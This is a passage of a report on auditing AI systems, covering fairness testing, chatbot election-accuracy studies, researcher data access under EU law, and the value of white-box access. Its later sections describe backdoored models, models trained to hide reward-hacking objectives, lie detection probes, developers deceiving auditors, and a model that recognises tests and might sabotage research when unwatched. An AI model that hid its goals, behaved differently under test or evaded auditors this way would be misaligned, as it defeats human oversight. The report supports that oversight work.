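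Small gaps still take many queries to find. *Global Sequential Testing for Multi-Stream Auditing* (2026), which applies the method to several streams of data at once, gives a bound on the expected number of queries. As the gap shrinks, this bound grows slightly faster than the inverse square of the gap. If a system approves 65% of one group and 55% of the other, an auditor who bets the ideal amount needs about 290 pairs on average. If the rates are 60% and 55%, the auditor needs about 1,170. Real auditors would need more, because they don't know the ideal bet in advance.

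Auditors can also choose each query based on earlier answers. Hartmann, Pohlmann and colleagues (2026) did this in *Audit Me If You Can* for models that give scores, such as one that rates how toxic a comment is. For each group of people mentioned in the comments, they measured the chance that the model scores a random toxic comment above a random harmless one. The fairness gap is the difference in this chance between two groups.

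The auditor first has the audited model score a small balanced sample of comments. The auditor then trains two small language models to reproduce the scores collected so far within a set tolerance, one with the largest gap those scores allow and the other with the smallest. Next, the auditor has the audited model score the comments on which the two models disagree most, because those scores should narrow the range between the two gaps most. The auditor repeats the training and scoring until the range is narrow enough, then reports its midpoint.

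Hartmann and colleagues first tried this on a model they had deliberately biased, with a gap of about 0.14. Their method needed 144 queries to bring the average error below 0.02. Random sampling with fixed shares from each group needed 5,956, or 41 times as many. They then tested OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini on guessing people's professions from biographies. Their method needed 340 queries there, and random sampling needed 1,748.

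The savings shrink when the auditor can accept a larger error. At a tolerance of 0.05, the biased model needed 80 queries instead of 452, and GPT-4.1-mini needed 148 instead of 212, a difference that could be due to chance. That tolerance is of little use for GPT-4.1-mini because its true gap was between 0.02 and 0.045, so an auditor who guessed "no gap" without making any queries would also have been within 0.05.

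The researchers knew the true gap in each experiment, so they could count queries until the average error over 20 runs fell below the target. A real auditor has to use the range to decide when to stop, and the range could be misleading if the small models are poor imitations. The auditor also needs a large pool of comments that people have labelled as toxic or harmless (about 50,000 in these experiments). The method therefore suits audits where labels exist and queries are expensive. It would help less with an election test, where most of the effort goes into writing the correct answers and grading the replies. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026) combines adaptive choice of queries with the kind of early stopping that betting allows.

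### Seven chatbots and the voting rules

The October test of seven AI services found that 13.9% of answers on voting logistics were outdated or inaccurate. It was part of a much larger project that the non-profit Innovating for the Public Good commissioned from the firm Dewey Digital. By late October the firm had collected 151,872 answers from ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, Gemini, Perplexity and two Google search features, covering every candidate in 63 close races. The researchers took their questions word for word from Google's most popular autocomplete suggestions, which reflect what people search for, but people may phrase a question to a chatbot differently, with more detail about themselves. In ten races the researchers also asked about common attacks on Democratic candidates. Without matching questions about Republicans, those answers can't show whether a service favours a party.

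Gardner reports that 5.9% of the answers on voting logistics could mislead a voter into missing a deadline, going on the wrong day or skipping a required step. Across all subjects, 5.1% of answers contained a clear factual error, or 10.9% if misleading claims are included. A service that often refuses to answer can have a low error rate and still be little help to voters. When the researchers asked four questions in Spanish in three states, 32% of the answers about voting were refusals, errors or blanks, compared with 14% for the same questions in English.

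According to Gardner, roughly a third of Claude's answers about voting were wrong or outdated, compared with a quarter of Copilot's and a tenth of ChatGPT's. If all seven services answered the same number of questions, the other four must have averaged about 7%. The ranking is hard to judge because the announcement does not give the size of the October sample. With 100 answers per service, the gap between Claude and ChatGPT would be 23 ± 11 points, which is convincing. The gap between Claude and Copilot would be 8 ± 13 points, so their order could easily be due to chance.

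NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers* (2026) reports Anthropic's objection that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used the developer interface. The non-profit that ran the test replied that it had got comparable results on the web interface. Microsoft said it had improved Copilot's election answers.

Anthropic's objection is reasonable in principle, because the public app has at least one safeguard that a developer's program would not display. Anthropic explained in April that Claude.ai users who ask about registration, polling places, election dates or ballots see a banner pointing to TurboVote, a nonpartisan service with up-to-date information. The banner doesn't make a wrong answer accurate, but it could stop some voters from acting on it. The dispute therefore matters more for the 5.9% of answers that could mislead a voter than for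 the 13.9% that were wrong or outdated.

Companies made the same objection two years earlier. After the Columbia University test, Meta told Quartz that the researchers had "analyzed the wrong Meta product", because Llama 2 was a model for developers and the public would use something else. In the Los Angeles Times' *AI doesn’t have all the answers* (2024), the testers acknowledged that developer interfaces don't always give the same answers as the web versions, but defended the test by saying that chatbots and other AI services run on these interfaces. That is a good reason to test the interfaces, because a newspaper or a county office might build its own voter guide on one. But a test of the developer interface can't by itself show what users of the app see.

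An auditor can settle the dispute by sending the same questions through both the app and the developer interface on the same day and having people grade the answers without knowing which route produced them. The sample has to be large enough to detect a difference. If Claude is wrong a third of the time and the auditor checks 50 answers from each route, the margin of error on the difference is about 18 points, so the app could be much better than the developer interface and the results would still look comparable. With 500 answers from each, the margin is about 6 points. Until somebody publishes such a comparison, Claude's one-in-three error rate is best read as a result for the mixture of routes the researchers used. The dispute matters less for the overall finding, because if all seven services answered the same number of questions, leaving Claude out would lower the error rate only from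 13.9% to about 11%.

### What outside tests miss

Companies change their products without telling auditors. Before February 2, Google's summaries in the States United study averaged 224.5 words, and 55.6% of them mentioned a state's official election site. The lists of links that replaced them never recommended an official site. The summaries returned on some later days, then disappeared again. A test on a single day would have described a product that no longer existed a week later. Microsoft's improvements to Copilot may also have outdated the October figures.

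Outside auditors can repeat a test to see whether a model's answers have changed. In 2024 AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit that studies automated decisions, put 817 prompts about elections in three German states to four models. It told the companies about the faults it found around the September 1 elections, then checked around the September 22 election whether the answers had changed. Only Microsoft's had changed. An outsider can't be sure whether the company fixed the fault or an unrelated update removed it.

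Graders also make mistakes, and these matter most when failures are rare. Suppose 1% of answers are bad, and a grader catches 90% of them but also wrongly fails 3% of the good ones. The audit will report a failure rate of nearly 4%. An auditor can correct this figure after measuring the grader's error rates on enough answers. In the June test, a language model graded all 600 answers to the loaded questions, and analysts checked 5% of them, or about 30. De la Fuente and colleagues put its accuracy between 92% and 100%. Even if it had graded all 30 correctly, its true error rate could be as high as 10%. They found that no model endorsed a false claim more than 4% of the time, and a figure that small could consist largely of grading errors.

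A system may also respond differently when it detects a test, in which case even a well-designed sample will misrepresent its usual behaviour.

Random sampling often misses rare harms. If a chatbot gives a dangerous answer once in 10,000 replies, an auditor who sends 300 queries has only a 3% chance of seeing one. Red-teamers can find such answers faster by searching for them, but estimating how often users encounter them requires a very large sample of real conversations. In its October analysis of 250,000 conversations, Anthropic found requests that broke its election rules in about 0.002%, or one in 50,000. A random sample of 30,000 conversations would more likely than not include no such requests. An outsider can write these requests and see how the chatbot responds, but needs the company's records to learn how often people make them.

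## Legal permission and data for outside researchers

To test whether a chatbot will write a fake notice sending voters to the wrong polling place, a researcher has to ask it for one. Companies' terms of service generally forbid that request, even from researchers. An independent auditor may therefore need the company's permission to test, as well as its records of how people use the chatbot.

### How a test can break the rules

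A company's usage policy lists prohibited uses of its models, and its terms of service make breaking that policy a breach of contract, for which the company can close the account or sue. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) found that leading companies' terms ruled out independent testing for most sensitive flaws. It also reports that companies had suspended researchers' accounts without warning, explanation or a chance to appeal. A researcher who loses an account also loses access to the model for all their other projects.

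The legal risk to outside researchers is hard to judge. *AI System Access For Researchers and Other Third Parties* (2024), from NTIA, the US agency that advises the president on telecommunications policy, lists possible claims for breach of contract, copyright infringement and getting round technical controls. American anti-hacking law is less of a threat than it was, because the Supreme Court read it more narrowly in 2021 and the Justice Department announced in 2022 that prosecutors should not charge people for good-faith security research. But a company can still sue for breach of contract, and a test for racial bias may not count as security research. At a workshop described in Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* (2024), Harley Geiger of the Hacking Policy Council, an industry group, called for laws that explicitly protect tests for bias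 and harmful outputs.

Some researchers respond by choosing safer subjects, such as testing text instead of more provocative images, or by sharing findings only with close contacts. Longpre and colleagues gathered these accounts from informal discussions among themselves and other researchers, so the accounts show that the fear exists but not how much research it has prevented. Geiger told the workshop that documented cases would help persuade legislators.

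### Safe harbours

Longpre and colleagues ask companies for two promises. Under a legal safe harbour, a company agrees not to sue over good-faith research that follows its rules for disclosing flaws. Under a technical safe harbour, it agrees not to suspend or restrict the researcher's account. Researchers need both because a company that has agreed not to sue can still end a study by closing the researcher's account.

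The technical promise is harder to keep, since software that detects misuse can't distinguish a researcher's request for a fake voting notice from a fraudster's. One solution is for companies to let trusted universities or non-profits approve accounts in advance. A university would review the plan for the voting study and vouch for the researcher, and the company would exempt the account from suspension. This would give companies less chance to favour researchers they like. The other solution, a transparent appeal after a suspension, is open to researchers without an institution behind them, but their work stops during the appeal.

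The legal promise guards fairly well against criminals who call themselves researchers, because it depends on conduct. Someone who generates fake notices for a study and reports the result keeps the protection, but would lose it by sending them to voters. The existing terms may also deter honest people more than criminals, because academics publish under their own names, while criminals can open another account under a false one. Advance approval carries more risk, because a thief could take over an exempt account. A company could reduce that risk by continuing to monitor exempt accounts and calling the university before it blocks one.

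OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the European Union's voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, and Meta refused. Signatories agree to give an adequate number of outside evaluators free access to their riskiest models, and not to retaliate legally or technically when those evaluators test the models and publish their findings. Evaluators lose this protection if they deliberately disrupt the service, misuse personal data or endanger the public. The code offers little to researchers who test uninvited, because the companies select the evaluators under criteria they publish.

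US copyright law forbids breaking digital locks, and researchers sought an exemption to study bias and other harmful behaviour in AI. In October 2024 the Copyright Office declined to recommend one. It concluded that the obstacles researchers described came mainly from companies' control of their own services, through means such as terms of use and account bans. An exemption would not have removed those obstacles.

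### Reporting a flaw

In software security, someone who finds a flaw usually tells the maker privately, allows time for a fix, and then publishes. AI researchers had no such routine at the time of the 2024 workshop. Nicholas Carlini, then at Google DeepMind, said his own procedure was to write a paper and put it online. A flaw in a model can also affect every business that has built a product on that model, and Carlini said it was unclear whom to tell.

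At the same workshop, Avijit Ghosh of Hugging Face presented a scheme called coordinated flaw disclosure. Developers would publish fuller descriptions of each model, so that people could compare its behaviour with what the developer intended. Automated checks would help verify reported flaws, and an adjudication process would settle disagreements. The range of reportable flaws would grow as people found new uses for the model.

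Settling disputes over reported flaws matters more for AI than for ordinary software. Everyone agrees that a leaked password is a flaw, but people can disagree about whether a chatbot's answer is one, as with the incomplete lists of candidates in the States United test. Disputes also arise because a model's answers to the same prompt can vary. If a model gives a harmful answer 5% of the time, an engineer who repeats the prompt 20 times has a 36% chance of never seeing it. A useful report therefore includes the number of attempts and how often the model failed.

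Bug bounties also pay researchers for the faults they find. OpenAI's first programme, in 2023, paid for reports of security faults but not of harmful answers from the model. In 2025 the company offered $25,000 for a single prompt that would defeat ChatGPT agent's safeguards on ten questions about biology and chemistry. Participants had to apply and sign a non-disclosure agreement. Ilona Cohen of HackerOne, which runs bounties, told Stanford HAI's workshop that HackerOne's programmes had reduced participants' legal risks and made models safer. That is plausible, though HackerOne sells the service. Bounties draw effort towards the faults a company has chosen to pay for, and a confidentiality agreement can keep the results from everyone else.

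### Subsidised access

Several developers give researchers free credits to pay for queries. OpenAI's programme, for example, has offered up to $1,000, which would buy 100,000 answers at one cent each. That is far more than a small team could grade by hand, so credits help most with work that a computer can grade, such as an automated search for prompts that defeat a safeguard. They help less with an election audit, which needs money for staff.

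Longpre and colleagues also doubt that these programmes choose fairly. Researchers had a strong impression that knowing someone at OpenAI helped, and applicants without connections sometimes heard nothing. The silence could equally be due to a backlog. Either way, a researcher who needs more credits next year has a reason to soften criticism of the company. Governments could remove that pressure by paying for access. NTIA cites a proposal from the research group GovAI for an interface with several levels of access based on trust. It would be connected to the National AI Research Resource, a US programme that provides academics with computing power.

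A company can also withdraw access that it gives voluntarily. Twitter, now X, ended free data access for academics in 2023, and Meta closed CrowdTangle, a tool for tracking public posts, in 2024. In *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access*, Boutopoulou (2026) describes a growing mismatch between the demand for independent evidence and the data available.

### A legal right to platform data

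Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act gives researchers a legal right to data from very large online platforms and search engines, even if the companies would rather not share it. The European Commission designates services as very large if they have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The research must concern "systemic risks", a broad category that includes illegal content and harm to elections, public health or children.

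Researchers apply directly to the platform under Article 40(12) for data that is already public, such as posts. Non-profit researchers can use this route as well as academics, according to *Researchers’ access to data, pursuant to Article 40*, a guide from the Romanian regulator ANCOM. Article 40(4) covers data the public can't see, which might include reported posts, internal moderation rules or the results of experiments on users. A regulator must first approve anyone seeking this data as a "vetted researcher".

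The regulator in the country where the platform has its EU base makes the decision. For most large platforms that is Ireland's Coimisiún na Meán. Coimisiún na Meán's *Vetted Researcher Data Access* lists seven things applicants must show:

- affiliation with a research organisation
- independence from commercial interests
- disclosure of who funds the work
- the ability to keep the data secure and confidential
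- a need for the particular data and period requested, in proportion to the research
- a purpose connected to systemic risk in the EU
- a commitment to publish the results free of charge

Applicants in other EU countries can file with their own regulator, which makes an initial assessment and passes it to Ireland. If the Irish regulator approves, it sends the platform a "reasoned request" for the data. The platform can ask for changes on the grounds that it doesn't have the data or that releasing it would seriously threaten security or trade secrets. The law firm Matheson lists mediation and a signed access agreement among the later steps. A researcher who breaks the terms can lose access at any time.

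This route opened on October 29, 2025, according to RPC's *Enhanced access to platform data under new rules* (2026). *If at first you don’t succeed* (2026) describes one of the first applications, in which Goanta and Iamnitchi's team requested TikTok data on paid political content around Romania's 2024 presidential election. The team applied as soon as the portal was available. The application was rejected on February 19, after about 80 working days, having failed five of the seven criteria.

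Some of the failures were in the paperwork. The applicants worked full time at two Dutch universities but did not prove it, because their documents were not in a language the Irish regulator accepts. There were also more substantial failures, including in their justification for the data requested and their plans for security and publication, even though two members of the team had taken part in a pilot on how Article 40 should work. Goanta and Iamnitchi concluded that an application needs a university's lawyers, data protection officer and security staff from the start. A small non-profit is unlikely to have all of these, even if it qualifies as a research organisation.

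Regulators had received 49 applications for data access under the EU's Digital Services Act by May 19, 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). None had succeeded by mid-September, according to a conference talk by Katrin Weller of GESIS, a German social science institute, which Bruns summarised in *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act* (2026). This route had then been open for almost eleven months, but the record so far can't give a reliable success rate, because regulators were still reviewing some applications and the earliest applicants had little official guidance.

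Companies differ in how often they approve requests for public data. The Weizenbaum-Institut, a German research institute, runs a tracker in which researchers record what happened to their requests. *Assessing the Operation of EU Social Media Data Access Mechanisms* (Bruns, 2026) reports that X rejected about three-quarters of applications and TikTok approved about three-quarters. Researchers report their own cases, so the true rates may differ. Some platforms refused requests for reasons the law does not permit. Approval doesn't guarantee usable data, since researchers have repeatedly found gaps when comparing the platforms' data with material they collected independently.

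### What enforcement has achieved

The Commission first requested information from 17 platforms about their handling of public data, according to the Berlin think tank Stiftung Neue Verantwortung. It has since opened several formal proceedings and accepted binding commitments from the shopping site AliExpress. In December 2025 it fined X €120 million, in its first decision that a company had broken the act. It did so partly because X's terms of service barred eligible researchers from collecting public data themselves. The decision also covered X's advertising archive and its paid blue checkmarks. A European regulator can therefore punish a very large platform for the kind of contract term that worries AI researchers.

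According to *Digital Services Act* (Peers, 2026), the maximum fine is 6% of a company's worldwide annual turnover. A company that ignores a decision also faces daily penalties. These powers also apply to non-public data, but no regulator has yet sent a platform a request for it, so the Commission has had no refusal to punish.

### Does Article 40 reach chatbots?

On August 31, 2026, the European Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large search engine. *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act* gives OpenAI until January 2027 to meet the additional duties. If a researcher applied that month and the regulator took as long as it did in the TikTok case, a decision would come in late April or May, and OpenAI could then ask for changes.

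Nobody yet knows how much of ChatGPT the DSA designation covers. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, point out that the service has 159.1 million search users in the EU, but that many conversations involve no search. The Commission calls it a "hybrid service". The Commission designated Snapchat's social network but not its private messaging, which suggests that it could also exclude chat without search. But the act also requires companies to assess "related systems", and the same model produces ChatGPT's answers whether or not it searches, so Vermeulen and Lemoine think there is a case for including chat. The argument seems strong for the model's general behaviour and weaker for records of conversations that never used search.

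The public-data route will probably yield little from ChatGPT, because each user's conversations are private. The non-public route is more promising for someone auditing its answers about elections. The auditor could ask OpenAI what share of users' questions are hard, such as those about rejected ballots, instead of guessing. A request for a table of counts would be easier to justify to the regulator than a request for a million transcripts.

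Companies without a designation have no duties under Article 40 (European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency, *FAQs*, 2025). Claude was not among the designated services as of October 2026, but Google's AI Overviews, the written summaries above its search results, are part of a search engine that was already designated. AlgorithmWatch was one of the first organisations to use the new rules when it requested Google's data on how the summaries affect traffic to other websites. Vermeulen and Lemoine describe AlgorithmWatch as already using vetted access, but if Weller's account is right, it had only applied for access at that point.

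### Donated conversations and company summaries

Outside researchers can study real chatbot conversations without Article 40 if users agree to share them. The best-known collection is WildChat, which academic researchers released in 2024. Through their own website, they offered free use of OpenAI's models to users who agreed to have their chats published. The collection has about a million conversations that anyone can read, search and grade.

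WildChat's users differ from ChatGPT's ordinary users. They found the service through a site for AI developers and could use it without an account, which probably attracted programmers and people who wanted anonymity. Collecting more conversations in the same way doesn't correct this. Suppose 2% of all users ask for help with a medical emergency, but they are half as likely as others to share their chats. They will make up about 1% of the users in the donated data, whether it contains a thousand users or a million. The models in WildChat are also several generations old. An auditor can ask a current model the old questions, but later messages in a conversation may make no sense if the model's first answer is different.

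Companies can draw on data from all their users but usually publish only summaries. Anthropic introduced one method for doing this, Clio, in 2024. A language model summarizes the subject of each conversation, leaving out personal details. Software then groups similar conversations, and a model writes a title and description for each group. Clio discards groups with too few people, and analysts see the remaining groups without reading the conversations. The method protects privacy fairly well and covers far more people than a donated dataset.

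A summary of chatbot conversations omits the text of the answers, which is what an auditor most needs to check accuracy. It might show that thousands of people asked about voting deadlines without showing whether the chatbot got the dates right. If the minimum group size is 100 people, a false polling address given to 40 voters in one county may be counted only within a larger group of conversations about polling places. The company also decides which questions to investigate and which results to release.

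Under one compromise, researchers write the questions and the company runs the analysis. *Research Opportunities and Challenges of the EU’s Digital Services Act* (2025) calls this "independence by permission" and warns that industry research often favours the industry. It cites work by Meta and two dozen prominent academics. A later independent study found that this work had portrayed Meta's platforms too favourably. The arrangement would be safer if an outsider could inspect the code and check a random sample of the records behind each result. Cryptographic methods can limit what that person sees.

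### Privacy and cost

Platforms objected to Article 40, arguing that their data is highly sensitive and researchers might handle it carelessly. They have some reason to worry, since in the Cambridge Analytica scandal an academic's app collected data on tens of millions of Facebook users, which then went to a political consultancy. Conversations with a chatbot can be more revealing than a Facebook profile, and deleting names does little to protect someone who has described their job, town and illness.

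Bruns reports the reply that the same platforms regularly sell such data. These sales cast doubt on the platforms' motives, but they don't make the data safer for a university to hold. The better reply is that researchers can often work with less data. NTIA notes that researchers already limit what they collect, obscure sensitive details and answer to ethics boards, and it recommends vetting them and monitoring their access. Article 40 goes further by requiring applicants to justify each kind of data they request. The failed TikTok application suggests that regulators take this requirement seriously.

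Those safeguards take time and money. Lawyers and security staff have to prepare an application without knowing whether it will succeed, and a study of several platforms needs a separate application for each. One Irish regulator handles most of the requests, so Goanta and Iamnitchi urge researchers not to lengthen the queue with weak ones. Standard forms and shared secure facilities would lower the cost for universities. Regulators could also process requests for simple counts over large groups faster than requests for individual records, because such counts put few people's privacy at risk.

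## What deeper access adds to an audit

Even with permission to test a chatbot and good data on what its users ask, a researcher still learns about it only from its answers. Casper and colleagues argue that this is not enough for a rigorous audit. A tester can show that a model fails by finding one bad answer, but can't rule out failure by collecting good ones. Suppose someone has secretly trained a model to write insecure code whenever a prompt contains a certain odd phrase, a fault known as a backdoor. A tester who doesn't know the phrase could send a million ordinary prompts and see nothing wrong.

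A tester who has the weights can calculate which small change to an input would most increase the chance that the model fails, make that change, and repeat. This is harder with text than with images, because a word can't change by a tiny amount, but approximations work. Researchers used this method on a model with public weights to build some of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2. The attacks looked like nonsense, and a person guessing at prompts would be very unlikely to type them.

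The tester can also disturb the model's internal activity directly, which triggers some failures more easily than any text does. Good behavior under these conditions is stronger evidence of safety than passing a list of prompts. Access to the separate parts of a system also helps, because many chatbots have filters that block dangerous requests, and from outside, a refusal by the filter looks much like a refusal by the model. An auditor who can't switch the filter off doesn't know what would happen if it failed. Training data can reveal problems that conversation would not. Researchers who searched widely used public datasets found hateful and child-abuse material that others had overlooked.

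When Google lobbied the EU over its AI law in 2021, it claimed that there would always be better ways to verify a system's performance than reading its source code, such as testing its inputs and outputs. Casper and colleagues call this claim unsubstantiated, but their paper surveys techniques and does not measure how much more often auditors reach the right verdict with deeper access.

### Trading access for queries

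Goyal and colleagues measured what deeper access adds on three audit tasks in November 2026. They replaced the human auditor with a probe, a small neural network trained to do one task. They varied how much of the audited model the probe could see, how many queries it had, and how large the probe was, which represented the auditor's computing power. At the lowest level of access, the probe received only the model's answers. At the next level, it received the raw scores or word probabilities behind those answers. At deeper levels, it received the model's hidden layers, the stages of calculation between input and output, starting with the one nearest the output.

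For each combination, the researchers trained the probe 64 times with different random settings. They drew lines joining the combinations that gave equally good audits. If a line runs from much access and few queries to little access and many queries, an auditor can make up for less access with more queries.

One task was to estimate a fairness gap, the difference between two groups in a model's average prediction. The researchers trained 1,650 tiny models with gaps of different sizes, each with five inputs and fewer than a thousand parameters. The probe used between 4 and 100 queries per estimate. With a fairly large probe, more queries cut the average error by 0.04 to 0.10. Making the probe larger cut it by 0.02 to 0.10, depending on the number of queries, while access to the model's internals cut it by only 0.01 to 0.03.

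This is to be expected, because a fairness gap is a property of the outputs. The value of computing power is less certain. An auditor can also estimate the gap by subtracting one group's average answer from the other's, which takes very little computation, so the need for a large probe may come partly from the choice of method.

Deeper access mattered much more when the developer cheated. In this task, the developer responds to the auditor's query with the model's answer to a different one. A lender could do this to hide discrimination, for example by reporting the decision on a similar applicant whom the model would approve. To make the swap hard to notice, the researchers chose the nearest input that produced the opposite answer with about the same confidence.

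Each probe's score is its AUROC, the chance that it rates a random swapped answer as more suspicious than a random honest one. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. Probes given only predictions scored about 0.50, regardless of their size or the number of queries, because a bare "yes" or "no" carries no trace of the input that produced it. On average, the raw score added 0.08 to the AUROC, the hidden layer nearest the output added 0.06, and the layer nearest the input added 0.05. The middle layer added almost nothing. More queries helped up to about 100 per model, mainly for probes with access to internals.

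Even with those gains, the detector averages only about 0.69, which is weak, although the average includes very small query budgets. The cheating developer in the experiment also passed on genuine internal activity from the swapped input. A real cheating developer might fake that activity too, though faking several layers consistently is harder than changing one answer. An auditor who holds the weights can do better by running the original query and comparing the results. This exposes the swap directly, provided the weights belong to the model that customers use.

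### Catching a model in a lie

The last task used four language models with public weights from Mistral, Google, Meta and Alibaba, with 24 billion to 72 billion parameters. The models had judged whether simple statements were true, sometimes after being told to deceive. A reply counted as a lie if the model had been told to deceive and misjudged a statement that it judged correctly without that instruction. The probe received the question and the reply, but not the instruction.

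Without access to hidden layers, the probes reached an AUROC of roughly 0.73 with 100 transcripts, and reached 0.90 with 3,000. With access to one hidden layer, they reached 0.92 with 100 transcripts, so adding the layer helped slightly more than using thirty times as much data. With 3,000 transcripts and the layer, they reached 0.98. Nearly all the benefit came from the layer nearest the output, and each further layer added 0.01 or less. Making the probe 25 times larger added at most 0.035.

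Results differed widely across the four models. Probes that used only the text of the replies scored 0.91 on Google's Gemma but 0.78 on Mistral's model. Full access added 0.08 for Gemma and 0.21 for Mistral's model, which was also the only one where more transcripts could make up for missing layers. A rule that set the same access for every model would therefore give auditors more than they need for some and too little for others.

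The probes did much worse on kinds of lie that were not in their training data. In one kind, a model denied knowing something when the user said they intended harm. In another, it changed its usual choice of answer under that kind of pressure. With full access and the most data, the average AUROC fell from 0.99 on familiar lies to 0.67 on unfamiliar ones. For lies about choices, the probes for Meta's and Mistral's models did no better than chance. Deeper access sometimes made these results worse. When the probe had access to hidden layers, more data also made them worse on average.

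A fall from 0.99 to 0.67 is large in practice. If the detector's scores for lies and for honest replies follow two bell curves of equal width, and the auditor accepts false alarms on 5% of honest replies, the detector catches about 95% of lies at 0.99 and about 15% at 0.67. If one reply in a hundred is a lie, only about 16% of the replies it flags at 0.99 are lies, and about 3% at 0.67.

Goyal and colleagues suggest that the probes may have partly learned to recognise how an instruction to lie affects the models' internal activity. Auditors mostly worry about deception that nobody asked for, so the lower figure is probably the better guide to what they could achieve today. An auditor could train a probe on many kinds of lie but would still not know whether they included the kind the model tells.

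These experiments cover only part of the argument for deeper access. They tested probes of the model's internal activity, but not retraining the model, using its weights to search for attacks, or reading company documents. The plots also show the best of 64 runs on the test data, and a real auditor would have no answer key for picking it. The results are better evidence about which resource helps most with each task than about how accurate a real audit would be.

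### Finding a hidden objective

Samuel Marks and colleagues tested human auditors more directly in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They trained a model to seek high scores by exploiting flaws in how its training graded answers, and to conceal this aim. Four teams who did not know the aim then tried to discover it. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues report in *AuditBench* (2026) that three succeeded. According to Goyal and colleagues, a team with the weights and training data found the aim, but the team that could only query the model did not.

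The result supports Casper and colleagues, but it rests on one unsuccessful team. That team lacked both the weights and the training data, so the result doesn't show which it needed. A company deciding what to share would want to know, because handing over weights carries different risks from letting auditors search a dataset.

A human team can play such a game only once, since afterwards it knows the answer. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore used an AI agent as the auditor and built 56 models for it to investigate. They planted one of 14 behaviours in each model, such as a subtle preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions, and trained the model not to admit it. The agent questioned a model at length and then made ten guesses. A guess that matched the planted behaviour counted as a success. The researchers repeated this 16 times for each model and each set of tools.

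With ordinary chat alone, the agent succeeded 35.5% of the time. The best tools were unusual ways of prompting. One gave the model raw text to continue, without the usual conversation format, while a helper model supplied many varied openings. This raised success to 58.0%. Having the model write the user's next message raised it to 53.2%, and supplying the first words of the model's reply raised it to 51.6%.

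Tools that read or altered the model's internals did less well. On the models that were easiest to audit, they raised average success from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models with stronger training against confession, the agent's success rate was nearly four percentage points lower with these tools than with plain chat. One tool, meant to push the model's internal activity towards honesty, cut overall success to 22.3%. With this tool applied, models often confessed to faults they did not have, and the agent followed the false leads.

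In other cases the agent had a good clue and failed to use it. Some of the models wrote code that just memorised the answers to a test. The internal evidence pointed to programming competitions, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and coding and didn't discover the memorisation. Deeper access gives an auditor more clues, but the auditor still has to work out what they suggest. A skilled person might do this better than the agent, which ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, and Sheshadri and colleagues expect the difficulty may shrink as agents improve.

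The two experiments conflict less than they first appear to, because no tool in *AuditBench* let the agent read the training data, which at least one successful human team could do. The best prompting tools also do things a chat window doesn't allow, so an outsider may need the developer's permission to use them even though they reveal no internals. A developer that wants an easy way to help auditors could start by allowing the operations these tools require.

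A failed search remains weak evidence that a model has nothing to hide. On the hardest group of models, the agent succeeded in 22.2% of attempts on average, even with ten guesses, and no tool beat plain chat by more than about two points.

### Information and time

A company can give an evaluator extensive access to a model but not the documents or time needed to use it. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* therefore treats model access, information and time as separate aspects of access. It combines them into three levels, partly to clarify the "appropriate" access that the EU's code of practice requires.

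| Level | Access to the model | Information | Time | Suggested use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Queries to several versions, including one without training to refuse; written reasoning; filters on or off | Main topics in the training data, system prompt, company statements about internal tests, performance of filters | At least 20 working days | Minor updates and low-risk models |
| AL2 | Also word probabilities, responses of the filters, retraining on the evaluator's data | Also detailed methods of internal tests, settings for tools | At least 20 working days | Models with much greater abilities |
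| AL3 | Also full internal activity, direct inspection of filters, retraining towards a goal the evaluator sets | Also contents of datasets, full internal test reports, safety training data | More than 20 working days | Releases that depend on the evaluation |

The paper judged in January 2026 that frontier developers could already offer AL2. It found no case of outside evaluators trying white-box methods on a closed model. The levels don't match other schemes exactly. For example, AL2 counts as grey-box access but includes retraining, which Casper and colleagues reserve for white-box access.

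One kind of access can partly make up for another. For example, word probabilities help an evaluator who has only a week, because they reduce the number of queries needed for a reliable result. But even with the whole dataset, an evaluator who could only query the model would find it very hard to detect a backdoor, and a thousand pages of documents are of little use to someone who has no time to read them.

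Having only a few days with a model limits what an evaluator can conclude. In early 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute had three working days to test an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, according to the system card, the report Anthropic publishes with a new model. The institute found no attempts to sabotage AI safety research in its set of tasks. But it warned that it had tried a limited number of scenarios, and that the model might sabotage research very rarely or wait until it was unlikely to be caught. The model was also good at recognising tests. When the institute showed it two conversations and asked which was the evaluation, it chose correctly 80% of the time.

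Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, received one version of the model on January 24 and another on January 26. It saw no flagrant misconduct in preliminary tests, but the model often remarked that it was being tested. Apollo decided it could learn little more without substantial new experiments, which would have taken significant time. It gave no formal assessment, and its published summary states that the testing should not count as evidence for or against the model's alignment.

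With several weeks, Apollo could have built those experiments and might have reached a conclusion. The institute could have tried more scenarios and made them more realistic. Evaluators with three weeks or less usually lack the time to design new methods or rerun tests that fail, so they tend to find only the obvious problems. Extra time would have helped less in determining whether the model misbehaves only when it is confident that nobody is watching. To determine that, an evaluator would also want to see whether the model's internal activity changes when it recognises a test.

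Longer testing is also harder on the company. Staff have to support the evaluators, the launch may be delayed, and the model may change so much during a month of testing that the results no longer apply to the released version. In this case, the institute later confirmed that its findings seemed to hold for the final model.

Auditors can learn things from a company's documents that they could not learn by testing its model. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed an unredacted copy of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6. In a separate review, METR examined Anthropic's case that the model was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. It agreed with the conclusion but found that the company's report did not give enough evidence for it. An evaluator who could only use the model could not have made that criticism, because it concerns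 the company's reasoning and not the model's behaviour.

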